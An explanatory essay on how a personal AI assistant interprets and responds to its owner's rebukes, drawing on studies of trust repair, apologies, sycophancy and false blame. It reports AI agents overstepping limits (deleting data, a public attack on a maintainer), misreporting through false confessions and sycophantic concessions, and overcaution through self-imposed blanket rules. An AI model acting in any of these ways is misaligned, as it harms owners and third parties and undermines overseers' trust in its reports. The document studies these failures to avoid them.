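Research on robots offers more evidence about how trust changes over time. It usually compares apologies, explanations, promises and denials. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, a delivery robot that made a mistake could explain that it had mixed up the room numbers, apologise and promise that it wouldn't happen again, or deny the mistake and blame the room information it was given.

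A single apology recovers part of the trust lost after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot across two construction tasks. Average trust was 65.3 before anyone had worked with the robot and rose to 76.5 after it delivered material successfully. Trust fell when the robot failed, and a sad face with an apology brought it back to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure in the other task, the same display recovered 38% of the loss, and trust settled at 61.0, a little below where it began.

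Trust is harder to repair with words after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that Esterwood and Robert found none of the four strategies fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. However, the robot kept failing, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that trust may not have had time to recover between failures. The result therefore doesn't establish that three failures is the limit for an assistant that errs only every few months.

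*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used a simpler repair. If an assistant says "never again" after the text to Anna and then texts the owner's brother a month later, it has probably damaged trust more than if it had promised nothing. The same review reports that denial sometimes did worse than no repair.

Researchers disagree about what a machine should blame when it apologises. *WSM-Aware HRI* favours apologies in which the robot blames itself, while *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation study in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. An assistant that reports honestly should choose the attribution that the log supports, even if another would restore more trust.

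Visible improvement appears to repair trust better than any wording. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own errors, cites robot research in which visible improvement raised trust above its starting level, while verbal repairs alone did less. Some participants whose chatbot had corrected itself, though, didn't regain all their earlier trust.

Most of this evidence comes from people interacting with physical robots they had no history with. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with owners of AI companions, whose situation is closer to that of someone using a personal assistant. One owner cut her agent's permissions to read-only after finding that it had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Another said of repeated failures that "after it happened so many times, I no longer had that patience." These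 are single cases, but read-only permissions stop an agent from modifying files, which an apology cannot do.

### Whether an apology predicts better behaviour

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, checked what models do after apologising. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They gave two copies of the same model a made-up result from a previous round. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate.

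After apologising, some models cooperated far more often than others. When told that it had defected against a cooperating partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next in about 73% of the games where it apologised and 41% of those where it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in only about 48% of games after apologising.

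Mistral also apologised when only its partner had defected. In the condition with no further history, it did so in all 30 games, and all 30 ended with both copies defecting. Its apologies did not reliably predict good conduct. After rounds in which both sides had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% of the time when it didn't.

No person took part in these games, and the models apologised for moves they had never chosen. The models also decided whether to apologise, so the figures can't show that an apology caused anything. They do show that the same apology can predict one model's next actions fairly well and another's hardly at all.

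Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested models on tasks closer to an assistant's work. They collected 129 errors that models had made during simulated tasks, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from the point just after each error. In each run, the model got no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan.

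In the customer-service tasks where a fix was known to exist, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its runs with a plan but never corrected it. Qwen3-4B admitted the error in 67% of runs and corrected it in 17%. Without a plan, the more common failure was not telling the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

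Nobody has checked the measure of admissions against human judgement, and most models were continuing from errors that another model had made. Still, admitting an error and fixing it are separate abilities. Dokme and colleagues count recovery in these tasks as complete only if the agent tells the user about the error, but they don't require an apology. For a personal assistant too, telling the user seems more important than apologising.

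### Apologies that make matters worse

An apology doesn't show that the assistant did what it is apologising for. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes new conversations in which the blogger complained about advice that ChatGPT had never given. ChatGPT apologised for recommending that she hire a giraffe, for telling her to trade a cow for three beans, and for setting dinosaurs loose in Central Park. It also listed steps it claimed to be already taking to deal with the dinosaurs.

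In a more mundane but more worrying example, someone told ChatGPT that it had given bad advice on when to plant radishes. ChatGPT explained the reasoning behind the advice and promised to tailor its answers about radishes in future, but it had given no such advice, and the promise would have no effect on any later conversation. An owner reading this response could not have told it from a real admission. An assistant with a log can avoid the problem by looking up the action before it apologises. If the log shows no text to Anna, the assistant should say so. The next section covers how far it should then give way to an owner who insists.

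A confession can be unhelpful even when the offence is real. After the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, the coding agent reportedly answered its user with a dramatic confession listing the rules it had broken. Replit's assistant had been similarly forthright about its own deletion the year before. A plain admission of the act is useful, but listing the broken rules adds little, because a model can repeat any rule still in its context whether or not that rule influenced what it did. The list also keeps the reader's attention on the agent's character, when the urgent questions are where the backups are and who gave the agent a key that could delete them.

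Grovelling gives the owner more work. If the assistant writes "I have completely betrayed your trust", she may end up reassuring it while her sister waits for an answer. A few of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants rejected even mild empathic apologies as submissive, patronising or exaggerated. The shares were only 2% to 3% each, but those apologies were two sentences long and came once. An assistant that apologised at the start of every message for a week would presumably annoy far more people.

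Retaliation is a rarer failure. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. It later apologised, but by Shambaugh's account it went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh was not the agent's owner, so his rejection was not strictly a rebuke. But the agent had responded to an objection to its work by questioning his motives, and it did so in public, where an apology couldn't undo what people had already read.

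### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. Anthropic also counts honesty about what Claude did and didn't do as part of good professional work.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec describe excessive apologies, hedging and disclaimers as text that wastes the user's time, and say that one apology per context is enough.

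Both rule out grovelling, and Anthropic's also covers the honest report. An assistant that says it has learned something should be able to point to a saved rule or a changed setting, because a conversation doesn't change Claude's underlying model.

### Three replies to the dinner rebuke

After the text to Anna, the owner wrote, "Are you kidding me? Don't you ever do that again." The table shows three possible replies line by line.

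| Part of the reply | Grovelling | Defensive | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I am so deeply sorry. I have betrayed your trust." | "You told me to sort out calendar clashes early." | "I'm sorry I texted Anna without asking you." |
| Harm | "You and Anna must be devastated." | "Anna hasn't complained." | "She may think Thursday's dinner is off. She hasn't replied." |
| Cause | "I was arrogant and careless." | "The work call left me no choice." | "I have no record of why I didn't check with you." |
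| Future | "I swear I will never let you down again." | "You can change my settings if you want." | "I won't contact her again unless you tell me to." |
| Next step | "Can you ever forgive me?" | None | "Shall I send her the correction below, or would you rather call?" |

The grovelling opening never mentions the text, so it would fit equally well if the owner were angry about something else. The defensive opening may be accurate, since the saved instruction exists, but in it the assistant defends itself before admitting what it did. The plain opening names the act without assuming which part of it she objected to. Writing "I'm sorry I interfered with your family plans" would be a mistake because it assumes, without evidence, what she meant by "that".

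In the grovelling reply, the assistant describes the harm by inventing feelings for two people, one of whom may not have read the message. "Anna hasn't complained" is true but misleading, since she hasn't replied at all. The plain reply describes the likely misunderstanding, which the owner can address.

An assistant that blames its action on arrogance, carelessness or having "no choice" is guessing at the cause, even if the first two sound like frank admissions. It should still say "I have no record", although participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study might well prefer any of those explanations.

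The grovelling reply makes a promise about everything the assistant will ever do, so the assistant will almost certainly break it. Telling the owner to change the settings herself leaves all the work to her. The plain reply commits the assistant to one thing, which the harness can enforce by disabling the messaging tool until she answers. It doesn't present this commitment as the lasting rule, because the assistant doesn't yet know what that rule should be.

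The final line of the reply determines what the owner has to do next. If the assistant asks for forgiveness, it is asking her to look after it. The defensive reply leaves Anna with a false message. The plain reply gives the owner a choice she can make in a few seconds.

In a defensible reply, the assistant apologises once, naming the act, after confirming in the log that it happened. It doesn't claim feelings or present guesses about the cause as fact, and it promises only what it or its harness can carry out. The rest of the reply covers the facts and the repair. If the loss is serious, the assistant also tells the owner how to reach the company behind it, which may owe her an apology too.

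The case for saying "sorry" is weaker than the case for the rest of the message. None of these experiments tested the word on owners whose assistant had acted against their wishes, so a developer could reasonably let owners switch it off. In the dinner example, the apology adds one sentence at the top of the report the assistant would send anyway: "I'm sorry I texted Anna without asking you."

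## Working out what the owner objected to

The plain reply to the dinner rebuke deals with Anna, but the assistant still doesn't know what its owner meant by "that". Owners rarely explain this unprompted. The assistant has to work it out from its owner's words, its own actions and what it already knows about her, and sometimes it has to ask.

### Kinds of objection

Most objections to an assistant's action concern one of six things. The table shows what the owner in the dinner example might have added if she had explained herself.

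| What the rebuke is about | What she might have added | What would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| The result | "You should have moved the work call." | A different choice |
| The kind of action | "My family is none of your business." | Leaving family plans alone |
| The missing permission | "I might have said yes, but you never asked." | A question beforehand |
| The timing or manner | "You texted her during her shift, and you sounded curt." | Waiting, or warmer wording |
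| The use of private information | "I hadn't told her I was working on Thursday." | Leaving out the reason |
| A bad day | "Sorry, I'd just come out of an awful meeting." | Perhaps nothing |

The same words can express different objections. Suppose two owners discover that their assistants have paid a plumber, and both write, "I can't believe you paid that." The first had been withholding payment because the plumber never finished the job, and wants the assistant to try to recover the money. The second was happy with the work, but the payment went out two days before payday and overdrew her account. She needs help with the overdraft and would be embarrassed if the assistant asked the plumber for a refund.

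It also matters whether the assistant broke an instruction or the owner has only now thought of one. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which classifies users' replies to coding agents, separates these two cases. It also distinguishes getting the details wrong from pursuing the wrong goal. It is hard to tell from the owner's tone whether the assistant broke an instruction, because she can sincerely feel disobeyed over one she never gave. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people supervising an agent changed their minds partway through tasks and had preferences they hadn't thought to mention.

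Real complaints are often this incomplete. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects conversations between programmers and coding agents. In one, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word, without saying what was wrong. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 331 messages from the same collection in which users corrected or clarified something. In 135 of them (41%), the user pointed to a problem without saying what the result should be. Programmers usually have the faulty work in front of them, so an owner who has just had a puzzled call from her sister may well explain even less.

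### Rebukes as messages

It is safer for a developer to treat a rebuke as a message about what the owner wants than as a penalty the assistant should try to receive less often, because an assistant can also avoid rebukes by hiding what it does. There is good evidence that people intend their criticism to communicate what they want.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, covering every possible step on a grid of nine tiles, and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock through scolding and praise to treats.

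The experiment relied on the fact that if a trainer rewards every step towards the house, a dog that only wants treats should walk back and forth along the path and never go in. Trainers who use treats as an incentive should avoid creating such loops, while those who use them to mean "that was right" have no reason to worry about them. In the experiment, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop in which, by their own judgement, a dog would accept the mixture of scolding and treats. The result was much the same when the scale offered only physical responses (36 of 40 people) or only spoken ones (35 of 40).

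But the trainers did not all mean the same thing by their feedback. Fifteen marked each move as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so their praise meant only that the dog was in an acceptable place. A dog that mistook one kind of trainer for the other would learn the wrong lesson, even if the feedback was calm and consistent.

An owner may also be venting, with no lesson in mind. The people in this study were calm, and the researchers had asked them to teach. The result supports looking for a message in a rebuke, but there may not be one.

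### The dinner rebuke as a calculation

To interpret a rebuke, the assistant can list what the owner might mean and work out how well each reading fits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines two numbers for each reading. The first is the prior, which is how probable the reading was before the owner wrote anything. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable her words would be if the reading were correct. The assistant multiplies the two and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

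*P*(*h* | *w*) = *P*(*w* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*w*)

Here *h* is a reading and *w* is the owner's words. *P*(*h*) is the prior, *P*(*w* | *h*) is the likelihood, and *P*(*w*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the readings. The result, *P*(*h* | *w*), is the posterior.

For "Are you kidding me? Don't you ever do that again", the calculation could look like this, with illustrative priors and likelihoods:

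| What the owner may mean | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages in my name without asking | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Stay out of family matters | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| You moved the wrong appointment | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| No unrequested changes at all | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.42, so the first posterior is 0.20 / 0.42, or about 0.48.

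The owner's words mainly count against the third reading. An owner who only minded which appointment was moved would probably have said so, and "don't you ever" is an odd way to put it. The probability of that reading falls from 0.30 to 0.14. The probability of the broadest reading rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.14, because "ever" fits it.

But the owner's words don't help the assistant choose between the first two readings. Both have a likelihood of 0.5, so the first stays twice as probable as the second only because its prior was twice as high. If she had once complained about the assistant meddling in a family birthday, the priors might be reversed, and "stay out of family matters" would be the most probable reading, at 0.48. The assistant's report of what it thinks she meant therefore partly reflects what it assumed before she wrote.

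The calculation also gives no probability to readings missing from the list. The owner may have been angry because the text revealed her work plans, or because she and Anna had just argued. A careful assistant would keep some probability for "something else", which is another reason not to treat 0.48 as an answer.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues built learners that use this kind of calculation. They first studied 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other could see the values and sent messages after each of ten rounds. Messages that only praised or criticised, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptions of what was valuable appeared in 34%, and statements of what the player should have done appeared in 6%.

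The artificial learners estimated how positive each message was and which features of the game it concerned, then used Bayes' rule to update the value they assigned to those features. Criticism that didn't specify what was wrong counted against every feature of what the learner had just done. By the same logic, the dinner rebuke counts against texting, involving family, moving the dinner and acting unasked.

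A literal version of the learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score when it played with people, and a "pragmatic" version earned 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, earned 44.3%. The pragmatic version also assumed that a teacher who merely names something likes it, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably bad. The second assumption suits a game with nine kinds of shape, but it could mislead an assistant, because an angry owner may leave out the most important point when it seems obvious to her.

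In a separate test, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% after learning only from descriptions and 50.4% after learning only from praise and criticism. An assistant would therefore probably gain from asking the owner to describe what she minded.

### How well language models read complaints

A language model can interpret a rebuke without explicit calculation because it has learned from a lot of text in which people complain. It does less well when the user's reaction contains no clear judgment or when there are facts the user couldn't see.

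Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to judge from a user's reaction whether a task had gone well. The first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence, although the attempt had failed. A later version was trained on a larger model's labels and could abstain when a reaction was too unclear. In a held-out test, it judged only 30% of the reactions, and its verdicts matched the larger model's on 92% of those.

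An assistant can read a reaction correctly and still learn the wrong lesson. Kongsilp also tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks where the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job. The model read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A personal assistant faces a similar limit, since its owner can object only to what she has noticed. If she complains about the text but not about the plan to change the restaurant booking, she may not know about the plan.

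Context helps an assistant interpret vague complaints. Liu and colleagues built a system that compares the results before and after a correction. In their example, a user rejects a product review script's unsupported claim about saving time. From the change between drafts, the system infers that personal claims must reflect the user's real experience. In tests, it did better than systems that stored memories, skills or fixed rules, but the corrections came from simulated users.

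An assistant could use the owner's choice of repair in the same way, without asking her anything extra. After the dinner rebuke, it offers to send Anna a correction or leave the call to the owner. Suppose the owner would let it send the correction 70% of the time under most readings of her rebuke, but only 30% of the time if she wanted the assistant to stay out of family matters. If she says "send it", the probability that she wanted it to stay out of family matters drops from 0.24 to 0.12.

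Neither Kongsilp nor Liu and colleagues tested models with a real owner who was angry about an unwanted action, so their results show more about where models go wrong than about how often models would misread such a person.

### Which question to ask

After the calculation, the assistant's best guess has a 48% chance of being right. Asking the owner a good question can raise that considerably, but many natural questions can't. The table shows how the owner would probably answer under each reading.

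| Question | No messages unasked | Stay out of family | Wrong appointment | No changes at all | Chance of guessing right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I check with you before texting people?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48% |
| "Should I stop changing any of your plans unless you ask?" | No | No | No | Yes | 62% |
| "Would it have been fine to email your colleague and move the work call instead?" | No | Yes | Yes | No | 71% |

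The first question wouldn't help the assistant tell the readings apart, however considerate it sounds, because almost any owner would say yes to it just after a bad surprise. Her answer might also leave her with a restriction she doesn't really want.

The question about the colleague works best because the two leading readings disagree on that case. Her answer gives the assistant a 71% chance of picking the right reading, which is the combined probability of those two. No yes-or-no question could do better, because the assistant can make only one best guess for each answer. The remaining uncertainty also matters less. If she says no, the assistant must ask before messaging anyone under both remaining readings. If she says yes, it should not move family dinners that conflict with work under either one.

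The question raises the chance of a correct guess by about 24 percentage points, so it is worth asking if it takes the owner less than 24% of the time she would lose to a misunderstanding. If a wrong guess would later take up half an hour of her time, that limit is about seven minutes, and answering yes or no takes a few seconds.

Listing all four readings would show which one she meant, if she answered. But the list is longer, and an angry owner might reply "all of it". "What exactly did you object to?" is shorter but leaves her to do all the explaining, so it is better kept for cases where the assistant has no plausible reading. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users often fell back on vague requests such as "Improve the flow", and often failed to restate their goal when a conversation went off track. Such a user may answer an open question just as vaguely.

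Current models don't seem to ask the right questions often enough. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Runs with a question did better than runs of the same task without one for four models, and worse for five. These questions were about tasks rather than rebukes, but a question the owner has already answered would presumably be even less welcome after a rebuke.

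### When the question should wait

The assistant should wait to ask about the colleague until the owner has chosen how to put things right with Anna, because only that choice is urgent. If it asked both questions in one message, she could also easily answer just one.

The assistant should wait longer if she has told it to leave her alone, or if she is busy containing the damage. In the meantime it can act on a cautious temporary reading, which for the dinner means messaging nobody unless she asks. This is a minor inconvenience for an evening, but it might be a serious one as a permanent rule. The assistant should store the open question along with the restriction. Otherwise compaction may drop the question and keep the restriction, with no sign that it was temporary.

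The next similar case is often a good time to ask. When two work meetings clash the following week, the assistant can write, "Shall I email Priya to move this? And is it all right to do that without asking in future?" The owner is calmer by then and can judge a real case instead of an imagined one, though she may have forgotten exactly what annoyed her about the text to Anna. If another clash is due within the hour, or the assistant can't finish the repair without knowing what she meant, it should ask immediately, however angry she is.

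This advice rests on judgement, since angry owners differ in how they react to questions. An assistant that has worked for someone for months should rely more on how that person has responded to questions before.

### How much weight anger deserves

The strength of a rebuke is weak evidence about which kind of action the owner minded. People tend to be angrier when more is at stake, but anger has other causes too. An assistant should therefore not decide how much to change from the strength of the rebuke alone, for example by making a small adjustment after a sigh and adopting a ban after shouting.

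How much an assistant can learn from anger depends on the owner. Suppose two owners each care a great deal about what was affected in one in five unwanted actions, and each writes furiously after 80% of those. The first writes furiously after only 20% of the others, so a furious message from her raises the probability that the action affected something important to her from 20% to 50%. The second has a short temper and writes furiously after 60% of the others, so the same message from her raises it only to 25%. An assistant that assumed both had an average temper would underreact to the first and overreact to the second.

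Anger can also grow because of what happens after the offence. Yue wrote in capitals because the assistant kept deleting, but she was objecting to the same thing throughout. If the assistant had based its new rule on the capitals, it would have mistaken her anger at its failure to stop for a broader objection.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided they communicated something. An owner who calmly writes "Please don't text my family without asking" tells the assistant far more about the objection than one who sends a row of exclamation marks.

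The outcome of an action also distorts the owner's anger about it. Suppose an owner asks her assistant to book a train for a noon meeting. It chooses the 9:10, which normally arrives at 10:45, over the 7:30. The 9:10 runs more than an hour late about once in 200 trips, and this is one of them. She misses the meeting and writes, "You've ruined everything. What kind of idiot books the late train?"

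Given what the assistant knew, the 9:10 was a reasonable choice. Taking the 7:30 would certainly have lost her 100 minutes, to avoid a 1 in 200 risk. Even if the 7:30 were sure to arrive on time, it would be worth taking only if missing the meeting were as bad for her as losing more than about 330 hours. Judging a decision by how it turned out, instead of by what was known beforehand, is called outcome bias. An assistant that simply accepted the rebuke would start putting her on early trains to every lunch.

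The assistant can still learn from the rebuke. The delay is almost no evidence about how often trains run late, but the owner's anger suggests that this meeting mattered far more than the assistant had assumed. If she was about to lose a client worth a year's income, the early train was the better choice, and the assistant knew too little about the meeting to see that. It should first help her reach the client, without lecturing her about probability. Later it can ask, "For meetings this important, would you rather travel early even if you lose the morning?"

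A bad decision can also go unnoticed because it happens to turn out well. If Anna had been delighted to move the dinner, the owner might never have complained about the text. An assistant that adjusted its behaviour in proportion to the owner's anger would change too much after a sensible choice that turned out badly, and too little when it overstepped but caused no trouble.

An assistant that writes down a user's mood can also keep acting on it after the mood has passed. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms during an unrelated chat. Five models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of episodes, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't said it. Four of the five then left critical information out of later answers on unrelated topics more often. After the dinner rebuke, a note such as "owner is easily upset, so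 keep messages short" could lead an assistant to cut reports the owner needs.

The owner's anger should affect how fast the assistant stops, how carefully it looks for further harm, and how soon it reports. The assistant should decide what to change based on the most likely meaning of the rebuke and on what the owner would lose if the mistake happened again.

### When the owner is mistaken

Sometimes the owner is wrong about what happened. The assistant may not have done what she accuses it of, or she may have told it to and forgotten. It should check the log first, and consider what the log doesn't cover. If Anna received a text that the assistant has no record of sending, it could have come from the owner's laptop or from another app with access to her messages.

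If the assistant ends the argument by confessing to a text it never sent, the owner will stop looking for the app that sent it, and that app can text Anna again.

Models do give in to false blame. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 mostly technical tasks. Each agent began with verifiably correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session. It then read a message or file that wrongly blamed this work for a problem. The agent couldn't reach the systems holding the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence.

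In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would take the secure site offline, but removed it anyway. The table gives results for six of the 14 models in the same harness, Claude Code.

| Model | Accepted the false blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
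| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame. An owner who reads a well-reasoned denial still can't be sure the assistant left her files alone. The harness also matters. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

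Mao and colleagues then told two of the models not to reverse any verified work without new evidence that they could check. Across four harnesses, this cut the rate of damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. The rate fell to 11.9% when the harness held irreversible commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The test can't show how often the same rule would stop an agent from fixing a real mistake.

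The rule also needs changing for a personal assistant, which should require evidence before it agrees with an owner's claim about the past, but not before it follows her instructions about her own affairs. For example, she doesn't have to prove anything to have her dinner moved back to Thursday. If an instruction rests on a mistaken belief and its effects can't be undone, the assistant should tell her so once before acting.

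### What kind of pressure makes models give way

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate, depends on more than how hard the user pushes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with 11 leading models, adding one line of pushback after an answer and comparing the result with the same conversation without that line. On 240 moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer by 25.5 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.0. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1. Insults changed the models' answers least.

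This suggests that an owner's shouting may be less of a problem than a confident false statement such as "You texted Anna this morning." But the users in this test only disputed answers. None accused a model of taking an action, and no model could use tools.

Some models changed their answers for good reasons. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. When it showed its working, it ended up correct at least 84% of the time. Under a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working. When the owner disputes the facts, the assistant should check the log again, as it would redo a sum, and change its account only if it finds a reason to.

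Agents may be more prone to sycophancy than chatbots. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes an increase in harmful sycophancy to the feedback loops and points of reconsideration that agents rely on. Memory can then make a single concession permanent. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents in the Hermes-Agent framework saved users' claims to their notes at rates between 20.0% and 72.8%. If an assistant stores "I texted Anna without permission", it will treat that as an established fact in later sessions. It should store what the owner asked for and leave out any accusation that the log doesn't support.

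### Correcting the fact and accepting the instruction

Suppose the owner writes, "Why did you text Anna? Never message her again", and the log shows no such text. The assistant has to disagree about the past and agree about the future in the same message. It could write:

> I didn't text Anna. My log shows no messages to her this week. The log only covers what I send, so the text may have come from your laptop or from another app with access to your messages. If you send me a screenshot, I'll help you find out which. I won't message Anna unless you ask me to.

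The assistant puts the correction first, in plain words. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models tend to bury their corrections of false statements under affirmative and indirect phrasing. If the assistant had opened with "You're right to be upset, and I understand your concern", the owner could easily have thought it was confessing. In the last sentence, the assistant accepts her instruction without making it depend on who was right.

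If the assistant acted on the owner's instructions, it should quote them and give the time. "On Monday at 9:15 you asked me to cancel the gym membership, so I did" is enough. It can then offer to ask the gym to restore the membership, and to confirm future cancellations with her even when she has requested them. But the assistant should also reread her original request. If she wrote "I should really cancel the gym", it may have taken a passing thought for an order, in which case her rebuke isn't mistaken.

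An owner may insist, "Yes, you did. Stop lying." The assistant should check once more, including any scheduled jobs and commands that could have started other programs. If it finds nothing, it can reply, "I've checked again, including scheduled messages, and I still can't find it. My log may be incomplete. Either way, I won't message her." It has no reason to argue a third time, because the owner can restrict what it does, and it can comply, without the two agreeing on what happened.

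## Turning one rebuke into a rule that applies where it should

Suppose that once the dinner is sorted out, the assistant asks whether it could have emailed the colleague instead, and the owner answers, "No. Don't write to people as me without asking." The assistant now knows what she objected to, but it still has to store something that will produce the right behaviour in three months, when it is about to write to a plumber and no longer has this conversation.

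### Four rules for one objection

The assistant could store any of these rules and claim to have learned from the rebuke.

| Candidate rule | Repeat offences it would allow | Useful help it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Never text Anna about dinner | Texting Anna about a birthday, emailing a colleague, answering the landlord | Texting Anna about dinner when the owner requests it |
| Don't message family without asking | Emailing a colleague, answering the landlord | Very little |
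| Don't write to anyone in the owner's name without asking | None of this kind | Routine replies, such as confirming a dentist's appointment, until she approves them |
| Never act without asking | None | Filing receipts, sorting mail, preparing drafts |

The rule about Anna and dinner stays closest to what happened, but it is too narrow, because it permits nearly every repeat of the offence, and too broad, because "never" forbids even a text the owner has asked for. The ban on acting unasked resembles the "hard rule" Yue's assistant wrote for itself. It protects the assistant from further rebukes but deprives the owner of useful help they didn't think to request.

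Suppose that in an ordinary month the assistant would otherwise write to someone unasked 12 times: once to Anna about dinner, twice to family about other things and nine times to other people. It also does 80 small jobs unasked that the owner appreciates. The rule about Anna and dinner would allow 11 of the 12 messages, and the family rule would allow nine. The other two rules would block all 12, but the ban on acting unasked would also make the assistant ask the owner 80 more questions a month, between two and three a day, about jobs she has never complained about.

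The rule about writing in her name is therefore the best of the four and the closest to her own words, though its limits are not always clear. A draft that stays in the drafts folder reaches nobody, so it is allowed. The assistant should ask before moving a calendar entry that has guests, because although this looks like filing, many calendars then email every guest in the owner's name. If she says "sort it out with Priya", she has presumably agreed only to an email to Priya about that matter. An online restaurant booking is less clear, because it goes out in her name but to a form. She said "people", so the rule probably doesn't cover it, and the assistant can check with her when one comes up.

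### Restricting at once, permitting only on consent

An assistant can reasonably restrict itself immediately after one clear rebuke, but it shouldn't give itself more freedom just because nobody has complained for a while. If it asks unnecessarily before emailing the owner's colleague Priya, the owner has to answer an extra question, whereas if it wrongly assumes it may email her, Priya gets a message the owner never wrote. Silence may also just mean that the owner hasn't noticed what the assistant did.

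A serious objection to this policy is that an assistant that tightens its rules easily and loosens them only on request will tend to become less useful, because people complain when something annoys them but rarely write to grant a permission. If each rebuke produced a rule that blocked one useful action in 20, and the rules overlapped only by chance, 20 rebukes would leave 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original help. The owner might not see why, because she knows about an unwanted text but may never learn that her assistant could have confirmed a dentist appointment. Asking first can also lose an opportunity, since a landlord may give the only repair slot this week to whichever tenant answers first.

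These objections apply mainly to broad, permanent restrictions. The assistant can reduce the damage by restricting itself no more than the owner's words support, and by asking for consent she wouldn't think to offer: "You've approved my last eight replies to the dentist without changes. May I send those myself from now on?" In some rebukes, the owner also gives consent directly. When she says "Stop asking me about receipts, just file them," she is objecting to too little initiative and naming the action she wants, so that one message is enough to let the assistant file receipts without asking.

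### Feedback that spreads too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how far feedback spreads beyond the cases it was meant for. They collected 100 instructions that each applied only in some situations, such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half and had GPT-4 write the rest. Then they compared ways of making a small model, Mistral 7B, follow the instructions.

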